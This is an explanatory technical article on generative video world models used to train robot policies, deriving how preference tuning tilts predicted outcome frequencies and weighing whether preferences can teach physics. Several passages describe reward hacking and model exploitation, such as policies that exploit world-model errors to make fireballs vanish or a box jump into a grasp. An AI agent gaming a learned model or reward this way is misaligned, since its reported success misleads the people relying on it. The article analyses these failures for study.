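# Preference tuning and physical fidelity in generative world models used to train agents

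## How generative world models are built, tuned and used to train agents

A generative world model is a learned model that predicts what will happen next from the current state or view and, usually, an agent's action. Most recent ones take a camera image and a command and generate the video frames the camera would record next. Robotics groups want such models because practice on real machines is slow, wears out hardware and needs people standing by. Many of the models started as ordinary video generators, which developers often put through preference tuning, a further round of training that makes a model produce outputs that people, or a model of people's judgments, rate higher. However, a robot learning from the video needs different things from it than a person watching it does.

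Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *World-Gymnast*, trained a robot arm inside a video model. Training starts from a single image of the table and a written instruction, such as to lift a mug. The arm's policy (the rule by which an agent chooses actions, here a large neural network) takes in the image and outputs five actions. The video model generates what should follow, then the policy receives the new image and acts again. This continues for up to 40 steps, producing a sequence of predicted steps called a rollout. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that handles images as well as text, then gives the rollout a score of one if the frames show the task completed and zero if they don't.

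The policy makes eight attempts from the same starting image. If two succeed, the average score is 0.25. The training algorithm converts each score into its distance from that average in standard deviations: about +1.6 for each success and −0.5 for each failure. It then adjusts the network to make the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. If all eight attempts get the same score, there is nothing to compare and the algorithm discards the group. Sharma and colleagues used a real robot arm only after this training, and the policy beat the imitation-trained one it had started from on three of four tasks.

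Two learned models, the video model and GPT-4o, determine whether this arm's attempt counts as a success. If the video model shows the mug rising in a grip that would really have failed, GPT-4o can judge the attempt only from those frames, and the policy is rewarded for a bad grip.

### From video generator to world model

Researchers do not agree on what counts as a world model, as a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory acknowledges in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026). A fairly narrow definition is the useful one for robots. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires a model to predict how the robot's actions will change the future, in a form that helps the robot decide what to do, so a model that only produces believable video does not qualify.

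Building a generative world model takes several stages, and NVIDIA's Cosmos models are a well-documented case. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes how the company cut about 20 million hours of raw video down to roughly 100 million clips for the original platform, filtering for high visual quality and plenty of movement. Some selection for appearance therefore happens before any human rater gives an opinion. The current generation, described in *Cosmos 3* (2026), first learns to generate images, video and sound from text, a single image or the opening frames of a clip. This stage includes no robot commands, and the smaller of the two main models trained on 31 trillion tokens (the small units into which the system cuts its data) during it.

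A second training stage of 2.4 trillion tokens, called mid-training, adds action data, which makes up a quarter of the mixture. The model learns to predict video from actions, to infer actions from video, and to generate both together. For a robot, an action here is a change in the gripper's position and rotation, plus a number for how far the gripper is open.

Underneath all these stages sits much the same objective, flow matching. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, used it to turn the video generator Wan2.2 into a world model for robots. In slightly simplified notation, their version reads:

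$$z_s=(1-s)\,z+s\,\epsilon, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FM}}=\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert (\epsilon-z)-v_\theta(z_s,\,s;\;o,\,c,\,a)\big\rVert^2$$

Here $z$ is a recorded clip in compressed form, $\epsilon$ is random noise of the same size, and $z_s$ is a blend of the two, with $s$ setting the share of noise. The network $v_\theta$ takes the blend, $s$, the current view $o$, the instruction $c$ and the sequence of actions $a$, and is trained to predict the direction from the clip to the noise. To generate a clip, the trained network starts from pure noise and takes small steps against the predicted direction.

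The objective rewards agreement with what the camera recorded after those actions. It has no term for whether a viewer would enjoy the clip or whether the motion obeys Newton's laws. With unlimited data and a perfect network, the generated futures would occur as often as the recorded ones. If a certain weak grip drops the mug in seven recordings out of ten, about seven generated clips in ten should show a drop. Real training falls short in at least two ways. First, the squared error adds up over the whole compressed clip, and a mug sliding two centimetres changes little of it, so an error that decides whether the task succeeds can add little to the loss. Second, the recordings may be unbalanced. When NVIDIA tuned a Cosmos 3 model to serve as a robot policy, it removed failed demonstrations from the data. That makes sense for a policy, which shouldn't imitate failures, but a world model trained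 on the same clips would have almost no examples of a mug falling.

A policy cannot yet act in a trained video generator, because such generators normally produce a whole clip at once, and early frames can draw on later ones. *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes a conversion that blocks the model's access to later frames, so that it generates video in chunks as commands come in. A faster version is then trained that needs only four denoising steps per chunk. In the last stage, the model learns to continue from its own generated frames, because it will have only those in use and its mistakes will affect its next prediction. NVIDIA reports the resulting models' image quality, response to controls and speed, and adds that their usefulness to a policy needs separate closed-loop validation. Closed-loop evaluation judges how an agent performs when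 it uses the predictions, whereas open-loop evaluation judges only the predicted video.

### Tuning

Why tune at all? Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Video Generation Models*, a survey of what developers do after pretraining, point out that a pretrained generator fits the likelihood of its data, and that the typical web video is not very good. Such models tend to reproduce motion blur and careless framing. They also lean towards near-still scenes, because small movements leave less room for visible mistakes. (Benchmarks track the amount of motion in a video with a measure called dynamic degree.)

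The simplest remedy is supervised fine-tuning, which continues training on better clips with the same loss. Human preferences influence the training only through the choice of clips. For instance, NVIDIA trained the image-to-video version of Cosmos 3 for a further 10,000 steps on filtered pretraining video, 1,000 manually curated videos and about 20,000 synthetic ones.

Other methods use comparisons. People see two videos generated for the same prompt and pick one, and developers fit a reward model, a model trained to score outputs as those people would. The usual assumption, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, is that the chance of preferring one video depends only on the gap between the two scores:

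$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x)=\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y^+)-r_\phi(x,y^-)\big)$$

The prompt is $x$, the chosen and rejected videos are $y^+$ and $y^-$, $r_\phi$ is the reward model, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. If two videos have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen; if one scores a point higher, it is chosen about 73% of the time. Fitting the model means choosing $\phi$ to make people's actual choices as likely as possible. The formula includes the prompt and two generated videos, but not the real outcome. Unless the raters know what would have happened in that scene, their choices can provide information about what looks right, but not about which of two believable futures was the true one.

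Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It trains the generator $p_\theta$ on the chosen and rejected videos themselves, always relative to a reference model $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is the generator as it was before tuning:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

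The loss falls as tuning raises the probability of the chosen video relative to the rejected one, compared with their probabilities before tuning. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the method keeps the generator close to its starting point. The probability of a whole video under a flow or diffusion model is hard to compute, so developers substitute quantities from the denoising steps, as Li and colleagues explain.

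Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) is the algorithm that trained the robot arm above, and it works on video generators too. The generator produces a group of $K$ videos for one prompt, a reward model or some fixed check gives each a score $r^{(k)}$, and each video's advantage is its score minus the group average:

$$A^{(k)}=r^{(k)}-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} r^{(j)}$$

Training makes the denoising steps that produced above-average videos more likely and the others less likely, usually with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Sharma and colleagues also divide each score's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation, and they drop the penalty. NVIDIA tuned its earlier Cosmos-Predict2.5 this way, using the reward model VideoAlign, which scores motion quality, visual quality and how well the video matches the text.

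The penalty is meant to limit reward hacking, which is raising a reward model's score without improving, or even while worsening, what the score was meant to measure. If raters tend to mark down jerky motion, a generator can raise its score by making motion smoother, but also by producing less motion.

The same project can use GRPO twice, first to tune the generator, which changes what the arm observes, and then to train the arm's policy, which searches the generated world for behaviour that scores well. Any bias from the first optimization becomes part of the environment for the second.

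### What agents use world models for

The first Cosmos report proposed most of the uses of world models that have since become common, but reported no experiments on them. Four uses matter here, and a wrong prediction causes different problems in each.

Producing training data is probably the use that best tolerates a world model's errors. The world model generates videos of a task, a second model works out which actions would produce the motion shown, and a policy learns to imitate the result. Developers can throw out bad clips and mix the rest with real recordings. Chen and colleagues note that synthetic experience may help a policy even when the response to actions is inaccurate, because the policy sees more varied images. Clips that remain after filtering do harm when they pair an action with a result it would not have had, because the policy learns to expect that result.

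Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training in the mug example, is much more vulnerable to the world model's errors because it pushes the policy towards any error that earns reward. If one odd angle of approach makes the generated mug stick to the gripper, training will teach the policy to use that angle. The policy also reaches situations that the model's recordings don't cover. *WMPO* (2025), another system that optimizes a policy entirely on imagined video, tries to limit this by fine-tuning the world model on a small set of real trajectories that reflect the policy's own behaviour.

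In policy evaluation, developers run several candidate policies in the world model instead of the real environment and keep the ones that seem to work. An error that lowers every policy's score by the same amount does not change the ranking, but one that raises the scores of clumsy policies more than those of careful ones can reverse it. The typical worry is success bias, a world model's tendency to show actions succeeding more often than they do, which hides the differences between policies that the test is meant to measure. Hou and colleagues make the general point that invented detail and errors over long rollouts distort the evaluation as well as reducing visual quality.

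In planning, the robot uses the world model while it works. It predicts the outcomes of several action sequences and carries out the best one. The predictions can be short, and a robot that looks again every few steps can correct itself, so slow drift matters less than in a long rollout. Planning fails if the model responds too weakly to commands, because the robot can't choose between grips when the model predicts the same appealing video for each. NVIDIA's first report describes the world model's accuracy as an upper bound on how well such planning can perform.

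### Appeal, plausibility, fidelity and faithfulness

"Realistic" is a poor word for what these uses need, because it covers several properties, and a model can have some of them without the others. In the mug example, the gripper closes near the rim, a little too loosely. In reality, the mug slips out and falls.

A generated clip might show the mug staying firmly in the gripper and rising smoothly in good light. This clip has appeal and physical plausibility, meaning that it shows something that could happen under physical law, since grippers routinely lift mugs. But it lacks physical fidelity, which requires predictions to match what would happen in this scene, with the right probabilities. A smeared, badly lit clip of the mug falling would be less pleasant to watch but more useful to learn from. A clip in which the mug slips and then hangs in the air lacks both plausibility and fidelity.

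The words "with the right probabilities" matter because the camera does not capture everything. In *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) treat a video as a partial and lossy record of an underlying world, and they distinguish a visually coherent sequence from a consistent world state. The image may not show how slippery the mug is, and the Cosmos 3 action code records only how far the gripper is open, not how hard it grips. Two scenes can therefore give the model the same input but end differently, and the best the model can do is generate each ending about as often as it occurs. A single clip cannot show whether it does. If the mug should drop in thirty of a hundred lifts, a viewer could watch a hundred clips of successful lifts and find each one plausible without noticing that the drops are missing.

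Action faithfulness is narrower. It means that the predicted future is the one the given action would cause. If the command was to close the gripper at the rim and the clip shows it grasping the handle, the clip does not follow the command, even if its physics is flawless. To measure this, Chen and colleagues ran 1,750 action sequences in a robot simulator, had world models predict video from the same starting views and commands, and compared the path of the robot's hands in the simulation and the predicted video. Some sequences came from expert demonstrations. Others were altered, transferred from a different starting position, produced by a learned policy, or drawn from the range of feasible movements.

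All six models trained only on expert demonstrations did worse when the commands differed from what experts do. Some of their videos broke down visibly, while others looked fine but showed the arm going somewhere it had not been told to go. The models with cleaner-looking videos did not always follow commands better. Among these models, Ctrl-World passed the visual checks on 96% of sequences and Cosmos-Predict2.5 on 87%, but the hand paths in Cosmos-Predict2.5's videos were closer to the simulator's, with an average error of 0.019 compared with 0.027 for Ctrl-World.

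Even this test covers only part of what matters in the mug example, because it tracks the hands but not the objects. A model could score very well by moving the arm exactly as commanded, even if the mug stayed stuck to the gripper.

These distinctions lead to three views of preference tuning. The first is that tuning for appeal distorts dynamics, because it shifts probability from futures that would occur to futures that people like to watch. The second is that preference tuning can improve a model's physics, because people and well-trained judges notice impossible motion left over from pretraining, which tuning can then remove. The third is that only the consequences of actions matter, so developers should judge and tune a world model by how agents perform after relying on it, regardless of how its videos look.

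## The case that tuning for appeal distorts predictions

One can argue that tuning for appeal distorts dynamics without looking at a single video. The argument needs only the objective that developers optimize and some assumptions about raters and robots:

1. An agent needs a world model that predicts each outcome of an action about as often as it would really occur.
2. Preference tuning makes a clip more likely the higher raters would score it.
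3. Raters score some outcomes higher than others, and not only some styles.
4. Agents act on the changed probabilities, and long rollouts and optimization make the damage worse.
5. Later training on robot data does not restore the original frequencies.

The mathematics here is solid. The weak points are what raters prefer and what later training repairs, because both are empirical.

### How tuning changes the odds

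A robot choosing how to lift a mug should weight the value of a successful lift by its probability, which it gets from the world model. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* describes the model's target as the environment's transition kernel, $P^*(s'\mid s,a)$, the probability of each next state $s'$ given the current state $s$ and the action $a$. Some departures from this kernel are harmless, such as the wrong colour for the table, but predicting the wrong frequency of dropped mugs can change what the robot does.

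Tuning with a penalty for leaving the reference model maximizes

$$J(p)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[r(x)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $x$ is a clip and $r(x)$ is its score, and all quantities are for one starting view and one action. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log\,(p(x)/p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x))$ over clips from the tuned model $p$, where $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for differing.

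This problem has an exact solution, which Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, discuss for language models. Putting both terms under one logarithm gives

$$J(p)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\!\left[\log\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{p(x)}\right]=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p^*),\qquad p^*(x)=\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z}$$

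where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities in $p^*$ sum to one. Only the last divergence depends on $p$, and it is smallest when $p=p^*$. So the best tuned model is the reference model with each clip's probability multiplied by $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ and then rescaled, an operation known as an exponential tilt. Nothing in the derivation is specific to text, and *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) obtains the same optimum for diffusion models.

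Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as evidence. This update makes sense for a chatbot, because its developers want answers that people like. It is odd for a predictor, because the tuned model then estimates what will happen after an action given that a viewer would like the outcome, rather than simply what will happen after the action.

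To see the effect on outcomes, add up the probabilities of all clips that end the same way. For an outcome $z$, such as the mug staying in the gripper,

$$p^*(z)\;\propto\;p_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\!\left[e^{r(x)/\beta}\mid z\right]$$

If the expectation is the same for holds and drops, tuning does not change how often each occurs, no matter how much it changes the look of the clips. For example, a reward for warm lighting does not change the drop rate as long as holds and drops are lit equally warmly.

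That condition is stricter than it sounds. A falling mug moves fast and blurs, so a reward for sharp frames would make drops rarer even if no rater cared what happened to the mug. The spread of the scores also matters, because the exponential gives extra weight to high ones. Suppose every hold gets the same score, and the scores of slips are normally distributed around that score with a standard deviation of 0.5. At $\beta=0.5$, tuning multiplies the odds of a slip by about 1.65, so a tilt does not always favour success.

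### Two grips

This example shows when the shift changes a decision. A robot's fast grip holds a mug 60% of the time. Its slow grip holds the mug 95% of the time but carries a 0.2 penalty for lost time. If a hold is worth 1 and a slip 0, the true values are 0.60 for the fast grip and 0.75 for the slow one, so the robot should grip slowly.

Suppose raters score every clean hold 1 point higher than every slip. Tuning then multiplies the odds of a hold by $e^{1/\beta}$ for both grips, which is a factor of 7.4 at $\beta=0.5$. The fast grip's odds of a hold rise from 1.5 to about 11, a probability of 92%.

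| Tuning | Fast grip holds | Slow grip holds | Value of fast | Value of slow | Robot picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 95% | 0.60 | 0.75 | Slow |
| $\beta=2$ | 71% | 97% | 0.71 | 0.77 | Slow |
| $\beta=1$ | 80% | 98% | 0.80 | 0.78 | Fast |
| $\beta=0.5$ | 92% | 99% | 0.92 | 0.79 | Fast |

In this example, the raters' preference for holding the mug matches the robot's goal exactly, but the robot still ends up with the worse grip. The slow grip was already almost certain to succeed, so tuning could add only four points to its predicted chance of success, while the fast grip gained 32. At this setting, the largest gain, 46 points, would go to a grip that works 27% of the time. A uniform preference for success therefore inflates the predicted success of risky actions most.

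The choice flips once the score gap divided by $\beta$ passes about 0.85. At $\beta=1$, under the Bradley–Terry rule, this means raters choose the hold over the slip 70% of the time, which isn't an extreme preference. Without a penalty, $\beta$ is effectively zero, and the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring clips. Korbak and colleagues stress that this collapse happens even when the reward captures people's preferences perfectly.

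Control theorists know the same problem from another direction. One way to find good actions is to assume that things went well and infer which actions led there. Levine's tutorial *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) shows that, in a world with chance in it, doing this naively also tilts the dynamics towards good outcomes. Instead of the average value of an action's results, the agent computes

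$$\beta\,\log\mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{V/\beta}\right]$$

which one very good result can dominate. For the two grips at $\beta=0.5$ this gives 0.79 for fast and 0.78 for slow, so the agent again takes the risk. Levine's remedy is to hold the dynamics fixed and let the reward change only the choice of actions. Preference tuning of a world model applies the reward to the dynamics, the part that Levine's remedy protects.

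### Picking attractive clips has a similar effect

Developers who never train a reward model can end up in the same place. Suppose they generate $K$ clips, keep the one a person likes best, and fine-tune the generator on the clips they kept. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out the result when people choose by the Bradley–Terry rule extended to $K$ options. Training multiplies each clip's probability by a factor that rises with its score and never exceeds $K$. As $K$ grows, the factor approaches

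$$\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p}\left[e^{r}\right]}$$

This is the exponential tilt with $\beta=1$. Repeating the process $t$ times is equivalent to tuning with $\beta=1/t$.

In the grip example, one round of choosing between two clips raises the fast grip's predicted success from 60% to 71%. Choosing among four raises it to 76%, and choosing among very many raises it to 80%. Two rounds of choosing among very many clips amount to $\beta=0.5$, where the robot picks the wrong grip.

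Selecting among real recordings has the same effect. If a grip holds 60% of the time and a filter happens to discard half the clips of slips, the grip will hold in 75% of the remaining clips, and a model that learns those data perfectly will predict 75%. A filter against blur or awkward framing might do this even if nobody prefers clips of success.

Mixing in unselected real data limits the drift. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model stays within a bounded distance of the real distribution but does not return to it while scores vary. If half of each round's data is real and people choose among very many clips, the fast grip settles at about 74% and the slow one at 97%, which keeps the slow grip narrowly ahead.

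Experiments on small problems agree with the theory. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), a generator of small images produced more and more airplanes, the most preferred class, over repeated rounds of selection, and real data counteracted the shift. Rare outcomes are the most likely to be lost. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) tracked a synthetic mixture with one small component, using a selection rule that favoured samples close to a reference set. When selected samples replaced the earlier data, the small component vanished in the runs with 100 and 300 samples. For a robot, the rare component might be the one lift in fifty that breaks a mug.

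### From one step to a whole rollout

A robot clearing a table has to grip more than once. Five fast grips in a row all hold about 8% of the time, but a model tuned at $\beta=0.5$, with the same tilt on each grip, would predict 65%.

The general result is the simulation lemma, which *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits to Kearns and Singh in 2002. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give it as

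$$\left|V^{\pi}-\hat V^{\pi}\right|\;\le\;\frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

$V^\pi$ is the expected total reward of a policy $\pi$ in reality, and $\hat V^\pi$ is its expected total reward in the model. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a reward $t$ steps away is weighted by $\gamma^t$, so $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective length of the horizon. The largest error in predicted reward is $\epsilon_R$. The largest error in the next-step probabilities, summed over all possible next states, is $\epsilon_T$. For example, moving one percentage point of probability from slips to holds makes $\epsilon_T$ 0.02. The second term contains the square of the horizon because an early error affects the predictions for every later step.

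For a rollout of $H$ steps without discounting, the bound becomes $\epsilon_R H+\epsilon_T H(H-1)/4$. With no reward error ($\epsilon_R=0$) and $\epsilon_T=0.02$, the bound is 0.45 out of a possible 10 for ten steps and 7.8 out of 40 for forty steps. Lobel and Parr lower these figures slightly, to about 0.44 and 6.9, by noting that a model cannot misplace more than all of its probability. When the only reward is for finishing the task, the same reasoning limits the error in the predicted chance of success to $1-0.99^{40}$, or 33 percentage points, after forty steps. Sharma and colleagues trained a robot arm inside a video model using rollouts of up to forty steps.

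These are worst cases, and errors in different directions partly cancel. Errors from a tilt cancel less because it pushes the same way at every step. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) gives the exact identity behind the lemma, which weights misplaced probability by the value of the future it moved to or from. Moving probability from drops to holds always contributes, while a wrong table colour contributes nothing because both colours lead to equally good futures.

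Jiang also gives a reason not to blame tuning for every bad rollout. In theory, world models' errors grow with the horizon no faster than those of most competing methods, despite their reputation for compounding errors. Jiang instead suspects the single-step error, because a small squared error on pixels does not guarantee accurate probabilities for what happens next. An untuned world model may have this fault too.

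### Agents that search for errors

The lemma compares the same policy in two worlds. Optimizing inside a model is more troublesome, because the agent compares many policies and keeps the one that looks best in the model. Lobel and Parr show that the agent's loss can be as large as the sum of the model's value errors on the truly best policy and on the chosen one. For the grips at $\beta=0.5$, these errors are 0.04 and 0.32, and the actual loss is 0.15.

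Model exploitation occurs when optimization finds a policy that scores well only because the model is wrong. In the classic case, from *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained a small network on 10,000 random runs of a Doom-based game in which the player dodges fireballs. A controller with 1,088 parameters then learned to play entirely inside the network's predictions. Its score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100.

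In early experiments, the controller learned to move in ways that kept the imagined monsters from ever shooting. If a fireball did start to form, the controller could move to make it disappear. Ha and Schmidhuber then varied the temperature, which controls how random the model's predictions are. At the lowest temperature, 0.1, the imagined monsters stopped firing whatever the controller did. The controller survived an average of 2,086 steps in the model but 193 in the real game, fewer than the 210 a player averaged by pressing buttons at random. At 1.15, the imagined game was harder than the real one, and the controller averaged 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in reality. At 1.3, its real score fell to 753.

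Nobody had tuned that model to please a viewer, but low temperature removed fireballs from its predictions, just as a strong tilt removes the bad outcome when a mug is dropped. The controller therefore never learned to deal with fireballs.

Later robot systems have the same difficulty. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026), a humanoid robot's policy learned to move its hand into a lifting pose, which made an imagined box jump into its grasp. The researchers ran that policy on the real robot, recorded what happened, and retrained the world model on the recordings. *PlayWorld* (2026) describes a less visible version, in which small errors in depth or contact shift the boundary between success and failure, and training gradually moves the policy towards situations where the model differs from reality. The policy appears to improve in the model while its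 real success rate falls. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, treats exploitation by a policy as the most stringent test of a world model, since passive checks can miss errors that optimization finds.

A preference-tuned model could distort predictions without generating anything as strange as a jumping box. At $\beta=0.5$, every clip of the fast grip could look normal, and the only sign of the distortion would be that the mug falls in too few of them.

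### Do raters prefer one outcome to another?

The argument so far assumes that scores differ between holds and slips. It would fail if raters judged only lighting and sharpness and those were unrelated to outcomes.

Raters judge more than style. *HPSv3++* (2026), a reward model for still images, learned from separate labels for aesthetic quality and for fidelity to the text prompt. The instructions for rating aesthetic quality included plausible anatomy and physical common sense. But a rater who marked down only impossible events wouldn't favour a mug staying in the grip over a mug slipping, because both can happen.

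Fidelity to the prompt is the more likely source of a preference for success. If the prompt is "the robot lifts the mug", a careful rater should mark down a clip of the mug falling because it doesn't show what the prompt describes. Video reward models, such as VideoAlign, commonly score fidelity to the prompt too. The preference for success would then come from doing the rating task properly. Developers could probably avoid much of it by writing prompts that describe the attempt but not the result.

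Raters may also favour whatever is typical. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites work by Zhang and colleagues (2025) in which annotators tended to prefer written answers to which an untuned model assigned higher probability, even among equally correct ones. If the reward contains a term $\alpha\log p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$, the tilt raises the reference probabilities to the power $1+\alpha/\beta$, which sharpens the distribution much as lowering the temperature does. A world model tuned this way would favour the usual outcome even over a good one, so a grip that mostly fails would seem to fail even more often.

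*World Models Dream of Success* (2026) examines success bias in existing robot world models. This bias does not settle whether tuning for appeal distorts predictions, because a model can acquire it simply from training data with few failures. The argument requires a comparison of scores for clips that differ only in how the attempt ends.

### The precedent in language models

Language models went through a similar change earlier. A pretrained model predicts text, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns it into an assistant. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's probabilities for multiple-choice answers matched its accuracy closely before this training and noticeably less closely afterwards.

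*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 and OLMo, two openly released models, with versions that had gone through RLHF, on nine collections of text. The tuned versions predicted the next word worse on all nine, even on the kind of chat data they were meant to handle. They also repeated themselves across answers. In 100 answers to the same short prompt, the most common sequence of about ten words appeared in 60 on average. Li, Shi and colleagues suggest that this narrowing helps an assistant write long answers, because it can predict what it will write next. A world model does not benefit in this way from making the world more predictable than it is.

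They then trained both kinds of model further on ordinary text from each collection, and the tuned versions still did worse. This result comes closest to directly supporting the claim that later training leaves the shift in place.

Newer results are less bleak. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models on answers to three large social surveys and measured how often two independent answers to the same question matched. Before this training, answers from three of the four models matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as those from human respondents. With enough survey data, all four models came close to the human rate. On programming problems, some models initially gave more varied answers than humans and others gave less varied ones, and training moved both groups towards the human level.

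Both findings can be true. *Predicting vs. Acting* compared tuned models with untuned ones that got the same extra training, whereas Skobelev and colleagues compared their models with the human data. A tuned model can come close to the data and still be less accurate than an untuned one.

Whether reinforcement learning damages prediction depends on what it rewards. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) used it to train a language model to predict how a computer environment would respond to commands, and accuracy on one set of tasks rose from 69.9% to 78.3%.

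### Does later training undo the shift?

Training on recorded actions turns a video generator into a robot's world model. This training does not reward appeal, and in the ideal case the model ends up predicting outcomes at their recorded frequencies, whatever the generator predicted before. Skobelev and colleagues prove a version of this for variety. They show that the model and the target differ in how often two outputs coincide by at most $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, with the divergence measured from the target to the model, so this distortion must disappear as the fit becomes perfect.

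In practice, the pressure to correct this error may be weak. Predicting 92% for a grip that holds 60% of the time adds about 0.38 nats (natural-logarithm units of prediction error) to the loss per lift. Slightly better shadows across a whole clip could easily reduce the loss by more than that. Training would eventually correct the grip prediction, but developers may stop long before then because the video looks right and the loss has flattened.

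The bigger problem is probably that robot recordings can correct the model only in the situations they contain, and developers may have removed the slips. For an unfamiliar grip, the model has to rely on what it learned earlier, including the bias from tuning for appeal. An optimizing policy also tends to reach these unfamiliar situations. If developers tune for appeal after the robot training instead of before it, no later training corrects the bias.

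So the fifth premise is plausible where robot data are scarce, but doubtful where they are plentiful and include failures. Researchers could test it directly by giving a tuned generator and its untuned original the same robot data, then comparing how often each predicts a drop.

Even a lasting shift is harmful only if the reference model was more accurate than the tuned one. Suppose that, after training on web video, the generator predicted that the fast grip holds only 45% of the time. The mild tilt at $\beta=2$ would raise that to 57%, close to the true 60%, while the strong one at $\beta=0.5$ would overshoot to 86%. Raters can also see some errors without knowing any frequencies. If a generator sometimes shows mugs passing through grippers, a tilt away from those clips would make its predictions more accurate.

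## The case that preferences can teach physics

People dislike physical errors that anyone can see, such as a mug passing through a gripper, so their preferences carry information about physics. Pretraining uses real clips, none of them marked as wrong, whereas every preference comparison includes a rejected clip. On this argument, if tuning for appeal distorts predictions, the cause is what developers chose to compare, and better comparisons would fix it.

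The exponential tilt supports this argument for impossible events. The fast grip really holds the mug 60% of the time. Suppose a generator shows a hold in 48% of clips, a drop in 32%, and the mug passing through the gripper in 20%. Raters give every possible clip the same score and every impossible clip one point less. Tuning at $\beta=0.5$ changes the shares to 58%, 39% and 3%. The predictions move towards the truth without making the grip look safer than it is, because holds and drops keep their ratio of three to two. This also means the reward could not correct the ratio in a generator that started with the wrong one.

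### What pretraining leaves out

*PhyGDPO* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes the physical errors of generators such as OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3.1 to a lack of negative training data. That claim is too strong in principle, because probabilities sum to one, so raising the probability of real clips lowers that of everything else, including impossible clips.

In practice, standard pretraining penalizes impossible clips only weakly. A generator that spends 20% of its probability on them, and is otherwise perfect, has a loss only 0.22 nats per clip higher than a perfect generator's. Pretraining also never checks clips that the network generates from pure noise. It trains the network on noisy versions of real recordings, so the loss doesn't include mistakes that build up only during generation. Preference tuning compares generated clips, so its training data can include those mistakes.

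Qian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RDPO*, give the example of a generator that may learn that pouring water into a cup raises the level, but not how far a given amount should raise it. Existing preference data would not necessarily teach this. Wang, Wang and Li (2025), in *PhysCorr*, criticize such datasets for recording judgments of visual appeal and smooth motion but not physical violations.

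### Building pairs from real recordings

Qian and colleagues' method, RDPO, needs no human labels. It starts from a real clip and its caption:

1. Add noise to the clip until nothing of it remains, and let the generator denoise the result completely. This gives the generator's own version, which becomes the rejected clip.
2. Return to the real clip and add less noise, stopping at step 42 of 50. If the steps are evenly spaced, the blend is 84% noise and 16% real clip.
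3. Do this several times with different noise, and keep the blend closest to what the generator had at the same stage of its own attempt. This limits how far the two clips differ in style.
4. Let the generator denoise that blend. The result becomes the preferred clip.

Both clips come from the same generator and share much of its look, but some of the preferred clip's motion comes from a real event. The automatic label can still be wrong for a particular pair. Qian and colleagues asked people which clip was more physically consistent, and the answers matched the label more often when the preferred clips stayed closer to the recordings.

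Training alternates between a DPO step on a pair and an ordinary training step on a real clip. The second round uses 40 steps of noise so that more of the real motion survives, and the third mixes both kinds of pair. Qian and colleagues applied this to LTX-Video, a generator with two billion parameters, using 8,000 pairs per round. They tested it on Physics-IQ, a benchmark that compares generated continuations with recordings of what happened. The score, out of 100, rose from 24.40 to 25.21 after one round and to 25.66 after three.

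That is a small gain, and the pairs account for only part of it. Ordinary fine-tuning alone reached 24.63 and the automatic pairs alone 24.71, so most of the first-round gain required both. DPO on 1,000 expert-labelled pairs reached 24.70. The automatic pairs were much quicker to make, but there is little sign that the model learned more physics from them than from the expert-labelled pairs.

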